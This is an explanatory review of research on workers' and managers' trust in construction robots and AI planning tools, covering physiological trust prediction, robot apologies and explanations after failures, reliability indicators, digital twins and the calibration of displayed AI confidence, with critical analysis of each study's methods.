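Some of the same researchers hope to detect misplaced trust early enough to intervene. In *Partial Personalization for Worker-robot Trust Prediction in the Future Construction Environment*, Chang, Gonzalez Garcia and colleagues recorded 89 students during the error-free and error modules. A cap measured brain activity with near-infrared light, a wristband recorded skin conductance and heart rate, and the headset tracked head movement.

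The researchers cut the recordings into 10-second pieces. Neural networks reduced each piece to its most informative features, and another network used these to predict whether the student's trust in the drones was rising or falling. The researchers used the questionnaires to label the correct answers, marking every piece from a module "increase" if the student's rating went up over that module and "decrease" if it went down.

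One general model was right on 71.8% of the test data. The researchers then randomly divided the students into groups and trained a separate model for each. With 16 groups, average accuracy rose to 77.5%.

#### What would a guess score?

Chang and colleagues don't report how often trust rose and how often it fell in the data, so it is unclear whether 71.8% is a real improvement over guessing. If the two were equally common, tossing a coin would score 50%. But if 70% of the pieces carried the same label, a program that always gave that answer would score 70%.

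A companion paper by Chang, Gonzalez Garcia and Hasanzadeh reports precision and recall above 70% as well as accuracy. Precision is the share of a model's "increase" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real increases that it finds. These figures don't by themselves show that the model does better than always answering "increase", which would give 72% accuracy, 72% precision and 100% recall if 72% of pieces were increases.

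#### Trust, or the drone strike?

The model may also be detecting the staged events. Most people would probably gain trust while the drones fly safely and lose it when one hits them. Suppose 80 of 100 participants follow this pattern and the other 20 do the reverse. A program that only identified which module was running would then score 80% without measuring trust.

It would have plenty of clues. People turn their heads or flinch when a drone flies at them. The error module also came later, when participants were warmer and more tired, which could change their skin conductance and heart rate.

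The researchers labelled each person's data separately because they knew that some students' trust changed in the opposite direction from what the events would suggest. Those students could provide a good test of the model, because if it detected rising trust in someone whom a drone had just hit, it would be detecting more than the collision. But the paper doesn't report the model's accuracy for them separately.

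The gain from 16 groups is also hard to interpret. Because the groups were random, it can't come from matching models to workers' personalities or experience. Each group had only five or six people, which may have made each person's signals easier for a model to learn. As with the gesture recognisers, the paper doesn't report a test on people who weren't in the training data.

Chang and colleagues recommend about seven groups as the best balance between accuracy and training time, but they never trained a version with seven. Going from one group to 16 added only 33 seconds of training time, so training time gave little reason to use fewer groups.

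#### What a supervisor could do with it

Even a perfect measure of changes in trust would not show whether the trust was misplaced. People should trust a drone less after it hits them. A system that treated every drop in trust as a problem might try to reassure workers who had good reason to be wary. To correct trust, the system would also need data on how reliable the drone was at that moment.

A system that judged a worker's trust every 10 seconds would make 360 judgements an hour, and at 71.8% accuracy about 100 of them would be wrong. Averaging over longer periods might reduce the errors, but each training label covers a whole seven-minute module, so the labels can't show when trust changed within it.

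The drawback for workers would be continuous monitoring of their bodies by or on behalf of their employer. A foreman might read a "low trust" score as a bad attitude when the worker was only hot or ill, and someone who needs the job may not feel free to refuse the wristband.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that personalised models raise privacy concerns. They assume that models for groups would reduce these concerns, and leave the question to later research. But every worker would still have to wear the sensors. They also propose sorting workers by traits such as gender, personality and self-confidence, so the employer would need to collect more personal information.

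To prevent collisions, a firm could monitor the drones instead of workers' trust. The drones' position, speed and distance from people are easier to measure, and recording them intrudes less on workers.

### What practitioners say they want

Trust looks simpler in surveys than in the simulation. For *Assessing Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots using Structural Equation Modeling*, Emaminejad, Kath and Akhavian (2023) surveyed 600 people in the US building industry and concluded that safety and reliability were the main reasons to trust robots that work alongside people. Most respondents said that if they noticed an error while using such a robot, they would be less likely to adopt it the next time.

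That seems to conflict with the students' reaction to MULE, but the survey question covers only errors that users have noticed and know the robot caused. More than half of the students thought the stuck block was their own fault. Practitioners might intend to stop using an unreliable robot but keep using it because they don't recognize its failures.

Respondents also mostly had to imagine working with the robots. They could watch a short video of the seven machines, but few had ever used a robot on a project (average agreement that they had was 1.87 out of 5). Their safety ratings for the seven ranged only from 3.92 to 4.05, although one demolishes concrete and another walks around taking photographs. The similar scores suggest that respondents were expressing a general attitude to robots more than judging each machine's dangers.

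The statistical model behind the conclusion was also weak. It used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a proposed set of causes and effects fits people's answers. The first version fitted poorly, so the researchers revised it and tested the revision on the other half of the sample. It fitted better but still fell short on some standard measures. Emaminejad and colleagues note that they did not test trust with a working robot.

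Respondents agreed most strongly that hands-on experience would make them more likely to accept a robot (4.41), followed by a training package (4.29). They preferred robots under human supervision (3.72) to unsupervised ones (2.95), and few thought a human-like robot was more trustworthy (2.36). These answers concern acceptance, though, and training that only shows a robot succeeding could raise acceptance without teaching anyone to spot a gripper fault.

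Earlier interviews had produced similar themes. For *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots* (2023), Emaminejad and Akhavian interviewed 11 construction professionals, who wanted robots to work without errors and to have a manual override. Only three raised privacy and security concerns, mainly about cameras. But the group consisted of executives, technology managers and superintendents, so it left out labourers, who are the most likely to wear the sensors.

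### Would experienced masons react differently?

With a headset, researchers can simulate accidents they could never stage on a building site, such as a drone hitting someone. Every participant experiences the same failure, and an eye tracker records whether they saw it coming. Simulations can also include physical strain. In one for roofing, Purdue University researchers had participants in harnesses nail real shingles to a sloping platform at a heat index of 107 degrees Fahrenheit.

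The students are reasonable stand-ins for a crew in its first days with drones, because all 105 in the mixed-reality study had worked in construction and none had encountered drones on a site. But they spent only minutes with the machines, so their ratings can't show how trust develops over a season or what happens after many stuck blocks.

Experience laying blocks could change the results in either direction. An experienced mason needs less attention for the wall and may have more left for the drones. They may also recognize at once that the mortar and position were right, and correctly blame MULE. But people who have worked around machines for years may have stopped watching them. The virtual sweeper ran over most of the road workers in the alarm experiment, and their experience made no difference. Chang and colleagues expect that experienced workers might be more complacent and more reluctant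 to adopt new technology.

Other researchers have begun to study workers directly. *Construction Collaborative Robots Acceptance Amongst Construction Workers*, by Man, Zhang and colleagues, examines how initial trust and perceived safety risk affect workers' willingness to accept robots. Willingness to accept a robot is still quite different from what a mason does when a block sticks.

Because MULE is a real machine, researchers could study this on a working site without a headset. They could log each time it failed to release a block, ask the mason what had gone wrong, and have a technician find the actual cause. Comparing the two answers would show how often experienced masons blame themselves for the robot's faults.

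## A delivery robot that apologises after a mistake

After a failure, a robot can stay silent and leave the worker to guess the cause, as the block-lifting robot did. It can also apologise, explain what went wrong or ask for another try. Researchers call these attempts to restore trust "trust repair". At Virginia Tech, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested an apology from a four-legged robot in two tasks modelled on construction work (*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 2025).

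### Fetching blocks and counting bricks

The participants were 30 students, 23 men and seven women. The robot had an arm for carrying things, a small screen for its face and a speaker. In the delivery task, participants built a wall of foam bricks and blocks, worked out how many more pieces they needed, and pressed a button on a laptop to have the robot fetch them. In the counting task, the robot went to the storage area and reported how many bricks were left. Participants needed that number for a short exercise on the laptop.

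Both tasks followed the same script. The robot first succeeded, showed a "glad" face and gave a brief spoken confirmation. Then it failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then paused briefly to reflect.

Participants rated their trust in the robot before they had seen it work and again after every step. They used a 14-item version of the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction), estimating how often the robot would show qualities such as being reliable, friendly or predictable, from 0–20% of the time up to 81–100%. The printed version includes "acts responsibly" twice, so that quality may have counted double. Participants also gave an overall estimate of their trust.

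After each task, the researchers asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The answer indicates reliance more directly than a trust rating does, but it is only a stated intention. The question also resembles the robot's own request for a second chance, so some participants may have said yes out of politeness.

### What 44% recovery means

| Moment | Average trust, delivery (0–100) | Average trust, counting (0–100) |
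|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the robot work | 65.3 | – |
| After success and glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Recovery is the trust regained after the apology divided by the trust lost through the failure. In the delivery task, trust fell 19.5 points, from 76.5 to 57.0, and then rose 8.6 points to 65.6, a recovery of 44%. In the counting task, participants regained 7.7 of the 20.1 points they had lost, or 38%.

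The percentage depends heavily on the starting point. Naderi and colleagues measure the loss from the peak in trust, which came after the robot had succeeded once and shown a glad face. If the loss is measured instead from the trust rating of 65.3 that participants gave before seeing the robot work, trust recovered completely after the failed delivery.

The difference between the tasks is small, and the paper reports no significance tests. The researchers say they randomised the task order, but they present the results as a single timeline with delivery first. It is therefore hard to tell whether recovery was weaker because of the counting task or because some participants had already seen the robot fail.

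The individual items are more informative than the total. The rating for "meets the needs of the task" fell after each failure, from 86 to 41 in delivery and from 81 to 42 in counting. The delivery apology mostly made the robot more likeable. After it, ratings for warmth and communication rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s, above their starting level, while ratings for competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

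Because the questionnaire asks how often the robot will behave in a certain way, the competence ratings have a rough benchmark. In each task the robot had succeeded once and failed once. Ratings in the low 50s were close to that record, and the apology moved them away from it. Two attempts are too few to establish how reliable a robot is, but an apology adds no evidence about that. (The paper's limitations section mentions "one retry" as part of the repair. If participants saw a successful retry before giving their ratings, some of the rise would be justified.)

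### Who would send it again

After one failure, 90% of the 30 participants said they would give the robot another chance. After two failures, 63% said so, a drop of eight people. Those who changed their minds commonly said that two errors in two simple tasks showed the robot was not reliable enough for construction. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan, no repair message fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after three mistakes (World Economic Forum, 2023, *Emerging Technologies*).

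For future work, 77% of the Virginia Tech participants preferred to use the robot for deliveries and 23% for gathering information. Those who chose delivery said that carrying things is tiring, so even imperfect help is useful, and that a failed delivery is easier to notice than a wrong count. Some who preferred counting pointed out that it is easy to count again, while a wrong delivery can cause rework.

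Age also seemed to affect trust. Trust rose and fell most sharply among the 12 participants aged 18 to 24, and the trust they regained after the apology soon faded. Among the eight aged 25 to 30, trust returned to its starting level or higher and stayed there. The ten over 30 gained less trust from successes but still lost a lot after failures. Naderi and colleagues suggest adapting robots' messages to the user's age, but these groups are far too small to support that.

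The Virginia Tech study also compared the five participants with the most positive attitudes to robots and the five with the most negative. The apology for the failed delivery did not raise average trust in either group. Enthusiasts had lost little trust before the apology, and sceptics trusted the robot even less after it. Several sceptics said that on a noisy site, under time pressure, they would prefer immediate action or an explanation to a scripted apology. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), another laboratory study, found that people generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies. The Virginia Tech result is weak evidence against that finding because each group had only five people.

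### Everyone got the apology

Every participant in the Virginia Tech experiment saw the sad face and heard the apology after each failure. The study therefore can't show how much of the 44% was due to the apology, because trust might have recovered anyway as the annoyance wore off. It also can't separate the effect of the face from that of the words, or show whether an explanation would have worked better.

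An experiment at the University of Bristol shows how much a comparison group can change a study's conclusions. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10.

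| Message | Before refusal | Just after | End of game | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

In the comparison group, about half the lost trust came back without an explanation, so the explanation can't account for the whole 98%. The robot returned after 30 seconds and went on helping, which probably contributed to the recovery. Because players had longer to regain trust than the Virginia Tech students, the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

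A better test of apologies is *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), a University of Melbourne study in which 54 people solved puzzles with a physical robot that made deliberate mistakes. Each person experienced three responses: silence, a vague apology that asked them to fix anything that needed fixing, and an apology that stated the cause. After stating the cause, the robot also corrected the mistake if it had failed to grasp a piece or put one in the wrong place.

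For these two kinds of mistake, both messages led to more trust than silence. Trust did not differ reliably between the vague apology and the stated cause, even though the latter came with a repair. When the robot had only frozen for 15 seconds, neither message increased trust. Several people said the silence left them unsure what to do, and one was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". A message can be useful even if it has no effect on trust, because it tells people whether they or the robot should act next.

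Across many studies, the benefit for trust looks small. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared trust repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Esterwood as saying the overall effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

### Should a robot restore trust at all?

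The main objection to apologies is that they can restore trust without making the robot more reliable. A worker who has just seen a robot drop a block has useful evidence of how reliable it is. If the robot's sad face persuades them to disregard that evidence, the apology has made their trust less accurate.

An apology can also be a legitimate way to repair trust, because one visible failure can make people avoid a machine that would usually help them. A worker who stops using a good delivery robot goes back to carrying blocks by hand.

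Evidence from medicine supports both positions. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors made diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each case. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Raising trust could therefore lead people to reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice.

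A delivery experiment at Michigan State University shows how to work out which error matters more. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 16 people who played an online game set in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, they could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30.

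The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, well below the 30 points for steering. It would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it to match steering. Any message that encouraged people to send the robot was therefore bad for their scores, though steering took more effort.

After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used a statistical model to infer from people's choices whether their trust was high or low, and how often it changed.

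| Event | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |

Denial preserved trust best and the apology preserved it worst. Trusting the robot was a losing bet in this game, so denial, by keeping people betting, did the most harm and the apology did the least. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that shift blame from a robot that is at fault. In their study, one successful delivery restored low trust about twice as often as the best message did. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 16 participants and did not include a silent robot for comparison.

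### Does stating the cause help?

In principle, an explanation has an advantage over an apology because it can help the worker judge whether the next attempt will succeed, which "sorry" alone cannot do. For example, the worker has a reason to try again if the camera was dirty and someone has cleaned it, and a reason not to if the gripper is worn out.

Explanations don't always work this way. One of the long explanations in the hospital game was that a smudged camera had caused the mistake and a member of staff had cleaned it, so the mistake would not happen again. The robots' success rate stayed at 75%, so the explanation gave people a false reason to trust them more.

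People may also respond more to the tone of an explanation than to its content. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students in a simulated military mission followed a robot or human partner that was supposed to detect explosives. After an explosion nearby, the partner explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger.

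After the robot partner attributed its mistake to a weak sensor, students' average rating of its ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 5, still below the initial 4.0. A weak sensor is a good reason to doubt that the robot will find the next explosive, but some students seemed to blame the sensor and not the robot it was part of. Ratings of the robot's concern for the student's welfare recovered fully, from 3.1 to 3.8. When the robot instead said it had chosen speed over safety, those ratings fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. That fall may have been the more accurate response, since the students now knew that the robot would put them at risk to save time.

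Every student got an explanation, so this experiment has the same gap as the Virginia Tech one. After the weak-sensor explanation, competence ratings stayed well below their pre-failure level, while ratings of the partner's manner or motives almost fully recovered. The same pattern followed the delivery apology in the Virginia Tech experiment.

Fixing the problem may work better than talking about it. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment that compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. Compensation did the most to raise trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again. A delivery robot could compensate by bringing the missing block, which would also give the worker new evidence of what the robot can do.

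### Lowering trust by stating limits

Naderi and colleagues use the term "trust dampening" for measures taken before anything goes wrong to prevent overtrust, such as telling people about a robot's limits or showing how confident it is. All the participants in their study read about the robot's limits before they started, so the study can't show whether this information helped.

Average trust in the Virginia Tech robot peaked after a single successful delivery. That would have been a good moment to state one of the robot's limits, but the robot showed a glad face, which may have raised trust further. A more useful screen might display a message that the block has arrived, but that the worker should inspect it because the robot cannot detect cracks.

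Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI that gave reasons why its advice might be wrong when users' trust was high, and reasons supporting its advice when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but did not stop people rejecting good advice. The method depended on users reporting their trust after every decision, which a bricklayer is unlikely to do. The researchers also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

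Explanations that only support the AI can make overtrust worse. *CRiDiT* (2026) reports a few cases from a test system for trust calibration. Trust was already too high in four of them, and such explanations raised it further in three.

### A message that helps a worker decide

A worker deciding whether to send the robot again needs to know what failed, how often it fails and whether anyone has fixed it. After a failed delivery, the robot's screen could show this:

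> Block not delivered. The gripper did not close. This happened on 2 of the last 10 trips. Nobody has repaired it.

Suppose a successful trip saves the worker five minutes and a failed one wastes ten. If the robot succeeds on eight trips in ten, sending it saves an average of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, so it is worth another try. If the crew needs the block urgently and a failed trip would hold everyone up for 30 minutes, sending the robot loses an average of two minutes, and the worker should fetch the block instead. The worker can make either decision from a message that gives the robot's success rate, but not from an apology alone. Adding "sorry" would do no harm if the facts came first.

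Ten trips give only a rough estimate, and the record should restart after a repair. The robot must also be able to diagnose the fault. If it can't, reporting "cause unknown" is better than giving a plausible guess, and an unknown cause may be a good reason to call a technician. For a brick count, the message could include a photo so that the worker can check the number without walking to the storage area.

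Naderi and colleagues also propose a limit on consecutive errors. After two failures, for example, the robot would either ask a person to confirm its work or switch to a safer procedure. The limit protects workers who are too busy to read the message and those who would forgive a third error.

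## Reliability indicators in a renovation planning tool

Site managers and project engineers can usually check a forecast before acting on it, but they can't check every one, so they need to know which are worth checking. A reliability indicator, such as a percentage or a traffic light, shows how dependable an output or the data behind it is.

### What managers say they need

*Enhancing Decision Support in Construction through Industrial AI* (Khanna, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), a study at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, examined what people wanted from AI during the production phase, when crews put up the building. Participants viewed a laser scan of a scaffold through AR/VR glasses and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also held interviews. The 19 respondents gave safety the highest average score of seven qualities and trust the lowest. Participants also named planning,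 regular inspections and dependencies between tasks as matters for site managers.

The study is weak evidence of what managers need. Ten of the 19 respondents were students, and the finding that older people trust the technology less is based on one person over 55. Khanna and colleagues interpret the low trust score as concern about the AI's reliability, but the scan contained no AI forecast or recommendation for respondents to doubt.

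Mirnig and others had earlier interviewed experts in building information modelling (BIM), in which firms share a digital model of a building's parts and their properties. These experts made more specific requests. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) lists nine requirements from the interviews.

| Requirement | What the experts wanted |
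|---|---|
| Source | Who or what supplied a figure, by what method and with what expertise |
| Age | When the figure was entered |
| Contractual penalty | Whether a penalty backs the figure |
| Level of detail | How coarse or fine the underlying model is |
| Limits of the model | Its properties, restrictions and uncertainties |
| Filters | Control over what the system displays, for privacy and ease of use |
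| Naming the source | A way to specify who supplied a figure and how |
| Use of AI | Which data and models any AI relied on |
| Earlier checks | Whether the building model or estimate has already passed a check |

Project managers trust a date more if the contractor has to pay for missing it. This is reasonable because the penalty gives the contractor a motive to meet the date, but it also gives the contractor a motive to hide a delay. None of the nine items on the list covers how often earlier forecasts from the same source came true, although this would be the most direct evidence of reliability.

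### How the tool graded its data

Fröhlich and colleagues built the first three items into a planning tool for renovation projects. The design drew on an Austrian research project about reliability displays. According to *CALIBRaiTE*, the project description from the funding agency FFG, dashboards at production sites leave users unsure of the data's quality.

Ten experts in digital construction tools, with an average of 11 years in the industry, tested the renovation tool by video call. Each read a one-page description of a seven-storey building that had gone 30 years without renovation, then used a dashboard that showed the costs so far and three simulated outcomes: optimistic, moderate and pessimistic. They predicted the cost of a project phase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each expert faced six situations in varying order, covering data of low, mixed and high reliability, both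 with and without reliability indicators.

The indicators had three levels of detail. A summary score covered a whole scenario, and a separate score appeared beside each key figure. When the user hovered over a score, a window showed the reasons for it as separate scores for the source, age and penalty, each with a short text.

Fröhlich and colleagues recommend showing reliability visually, for example with a traffic light. Several participants wanted the age limits set in working days instead of hours, for example green for data up to two days old, yellow for three or four days and red for anything older. The dashboard already used colour to show how close costs were to a set limit, so designers would need to ensure that managers don't mistake poor data for a cost overrun.

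The summary score depends on how much weight each factor gets. Nine of the experts suggested weights, which averaged 56% for source, 28% for age and 16% for penalty, but individual answers differed widely. For example, a hypothetical estimate might score 40 out of 100 for source, 90 for age and 100 for penalty. Its summary score would be 53 with one expert's weights (75%, 20% and 5%) and 73 with another's (40%, 30% and 30%). If green started at 70, the estimate would get a green light only with the second expert's weights. Participants wanted to set the weights for each project themselves, but then a green light might not mean the same thing on different projects.

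Regardless of the weights chosen, the score measures the quality of the data used in a forecast, so a score of 73 does not mean that the forecast has a 73% chance of being right.

### What the experts did

| Response | Without indicators | With indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the moderate scenario | 4 | 4 |
| Chose a scenario according to the indicated reliability | – | 4 |
| Could not make a prediction | 6 | 2 |

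The indicators seem to have made the experts more willing to predict. Four who could not make a prediction without indicators made one with them, and none did the reverse. This could still be chance, because if each change were equally likely in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

Making more predictions does not necessarily mean making better ones. The project was fictitious and had no final cost to compare the answers with, so the rates at which participants followed right and wrong advice cannot be calculated. The two experts who never made a prediction said they lacked information about progress on site. On a real project, waiting for that information before making a prediction might be the best response.

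Fröhlich and colleagues describe the four people who followed the indicators as calibrating their reliance. But poor data widen the range of likely costs in both directions. Choosing the pessimistic scenario in response is a sensible way to protect the budget, but the prediction may be no more accurate. Those who chose the moderate scenario had other reasons. One called it a "Solomonic decision", and another said that higher costs "would not be acceptable", which concerns the budget rather than what the work will cost.

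The paper's counts of each confidence rating give these averages:

| Reliability of the data | Confidence without indicators (1–5) | Confidence with indicators (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Mixed | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| High | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The researchers expected well-calibrated participants to be more confident with reliable data and less confident with unreliable data. Confidence rose for reliable data (p = 0.039), but it also rose slightly when the indicators marked the data as poor. Perhaps people who know nothing about the data's quality assume the worst, so even a poor rating reassures them. With so few participants, that small rise may also be due to chance, as may the difference in confidence between low and high reliability when the indicators were on (p = 0.059).

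Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's answers raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

### What the experts said

After the prediction tasks, the experts rated both versions of the tool from 1 to 5. These are six of the 11 comparisons:

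| Rating | Without indicators | With indicators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and competence | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Usefulness | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Trust in it as good decision support | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| Trust in the system | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.17 |
| Intention to use it | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| Ease of use | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Only the effects on reliability and usefulness were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 11 tests. Fröhlich and colleagues overstate the effect on perceived reliability when they call it robust.

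The ratings also cover each version as a whole, so they don't show whether trust fell when the data were poor. The indicators made the tool seem more competent without improving its cost forecasts. Some of the rise in perceived competence may be justified, since a tool that shows when its data are weak is more useful than one that doesn't.

The experts preferred more detail on the screen. Their average agreement was 4.7 for the explanations, 4.2 for a score beside each key figure and 3.7 for the summary score. One expert said a single score that covered everything would be "the world formula", because a contract alone can contain more than 50 criteria.

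They also wanted better explanations. Several cared more about the role of the person who entered a figure, such as auditor or contractor, than about that person's years of experience. Most trusted automatically recorded data more than typed entries. For a renovation, though, one expert would believe an experienced engineer over an AI, because old buildings have many features that computers cannot measure.

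The tool presented all three levels together, so any of them could have prompted the extra predictions. The experts were enthusiastic about explanations, but that doesn't show that explanations helped them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a different test, in which explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People were somewhat more confident when the AI's certainty was high, with or without the explanation.

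### Ten people using a tool for the first time

Eight of the ten experts made a prediction with indicators. In a larger group of similar experts, the share could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. The participants were also unusual. They specialised in digital building models, all worked in Austria's construction sector, and seven had never encountered a reliability indicator at work. A member of the development team presented the prototype, which may have made criticism awkward.

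Participants were using the tool for the first time, so none had yet seen a green estimate turn out wrong or a red one turn out right. They said that their trust develops over time and depends partly on the supplier's reputation. After a year, a manager might rely on the indicators more, or might have learned to ignore them.

A study of this size is better at uncovering reasons than at measuring effects. It showed that some professionals will refuse to predict when they lack information, which an experiment that forces everyone to choose an answer would miss. They mostly lacked information on progress and performance. Before a firm spends money on such a display, it would need to test, on past projects with known final costs, whether managers predict those costs more accurately with the indicators.

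### One delivery date shown in three ways

Suppose a renovation tool forecasts that new windows will arrive on 14 May. The manager can book the fitting crew for 15 May or for a week later.

| What the screen shows | What the manager can do |
|---|---|
| "Windows arrive 14 May" | Accept the date, or phone the supplier about every delivery |
| "Windows arrive 14 May. Chance of arriving on time: 60%" | Compare the cost of booking early with the cost of waiting |
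| "Windows arrive 14 May. Low reliability: the sales office entered this date 12 days ago and the factory has not confirmed it" | Phone the factory and ask for a new date |

Suppose a manager can book a crew early or wait a week. If the manager books early and the windows are late, the idle crew costs €6,000. If the manager waits and the windows are on time, the scaffold hire costs €2,000. Late windows always arrive within the week. At a 60% chance of on-time delivery, booking early loses an average of 0.4 × €6,000 = €2,400 and waiting loses 0.6 × €2,000 = €1,200, so the manager should wait. Booking early is better only when the chance is above 75%.

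This calculation requires a real probability. A data-quality score of 60, like those in the Austrian tool, would look similar on the screen but could not be used this way.

A manager who knows why reliability is low can do something about the uncertainty. If the factory knows when the windows will leave, the manager can book the right day with one call and save an average of €1,200 compared with waiting. A manager who spoke to the factory yesterday can also disregard the warning about old data. The reason alone doesn't show how likely a delay is, so the most useful screen would give both the percentage and the reason.

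### Digital twins when plans go wrong

A forecast also becomes less reliable as the project changes. A digital twin is a digital model that updates with data from the real project, so in principle it can keep forecasts current. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness of Construction Managers using Human-centered Digital Twins*, Čustović, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what managers would need from a digital twin during disruptions such as late deliveries and bad weather. They held 16 interviews with 13 experts and observed work at three factories that make precast building elements and two sites where crews assemble them.

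Factory managers mostly followed overall output and switched to the details of a single order when it became urgent. In the most automated factory, alerts about delays made problems easier to notice. That saves time, but a manager who waits for alerts may miss problems that the system doesn't flag.

Site managers had to keep going back over the same information. When the weather forecast changed, they worked out which jobs it affected, checked the deliveries and then looked at the schedule again. Output figures meant little on their own, since crews get faster as they learn a job. Anticipating the effects of a disruption was the hardest part of situation awareness, and managers mostly relied on experience to do it.

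Just before one interview, a foreman told the site manager that steel girders were late, which would hold up the concrete slabs. A digital twin would have kept showing the slabs on schedule until someone entered the delay or a sensor detected it. The age of the data therefore matters even in a "live" model.

Čustović and colleagues recommend that a twin show forecasts as ranges with their assumptions. It could predict 40 to 60 assembled elements by Friday, rather than 50, given stable weather and the crew's recent progress. A manager who sees rain coming would know that the forecast no longer holds. The range also needs a probability, because a manager would plan differently if the result fell outside it one week in 20 than if it did so every other week.

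Uncertainty can also appear on the building model itself. *Vagueness visualization in building models* (2020) describes several ways to show it, including animations and virtual walkthroughs. In a survey and interviews, participants could understand how uncertain the information was and how this affected the design.

Čustović and colleagues did not test whether their recommendations improve managers' awareness. In an earlier case study they discuss, a control room with large interactive displays made weekly planning meetings shorter and more productive, but they note that it remained unclear how the displays affected managers' day-to-day understanding of the site.

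### When the indicator is wrong

The construction group STRABAG uses an AI system called DARIA to forecast the financial results of its transport infrastructure projects. Grims, Karas and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Rollout of a Trusted AI-Based Approach to Identify Financial Risks*, explain that the system learned from about 10,000 completed projects. A chart shows the probability of each of four results, from "top" to "flop", and how it changes from month to month. The version for projects three months old identifies 64% of eventual flops, and the 12-month version identifies 89%. A reassuring forecast after three months is therefore weak evidence that a project will not flop.

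Thirty managers and controllers in 10 countries tried DARIA on more than 100 projects, and 75% said its predictions matched their own assessment, which made them more confident in the system. But a forecast that agrees with the manager adds little. The researchers, four of whom worked for STRABAG, were most concerned about cases where DARIA signals a risk that the company's other figures don't show. Checking whether DARIA is right in those cases requires comparing its forecasts with final results.

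The pilot users also found that DARIA gave too little weight to winter breaks, so its forecasts became too optimistic while work was paused. The probabilities on the chart come from the same model, so they would be wrong at the same time and users could not rely on them to spot the error. The Austrian tool's scores for source, age and penalty don't depend on the forecasting model, so they would stay green if the data were good but the model was bad.

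People rarely notice without help that an indicator is misleading. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The confidence it displayed averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice (percentage points) | Noticed the confidence was wrong |
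|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

When the displayed confidence was off by only 10 points in either direction, the benefit of the advice fell by about 40%. People accepted more wrong answers when the confidence was too high and rejected more right ones when it was too low.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed fewer wrong answers, but they also began to reject right ones, and overall results did not improve significantly. Warning users that a confidence percentage is too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it.

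*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), however, cites earlier research in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's final decisions. This can happen when the AI is usually right and people follow it too little. Exaggeration would be risky on a building site, because managers would be less likely to check the forecasts that are wrong.

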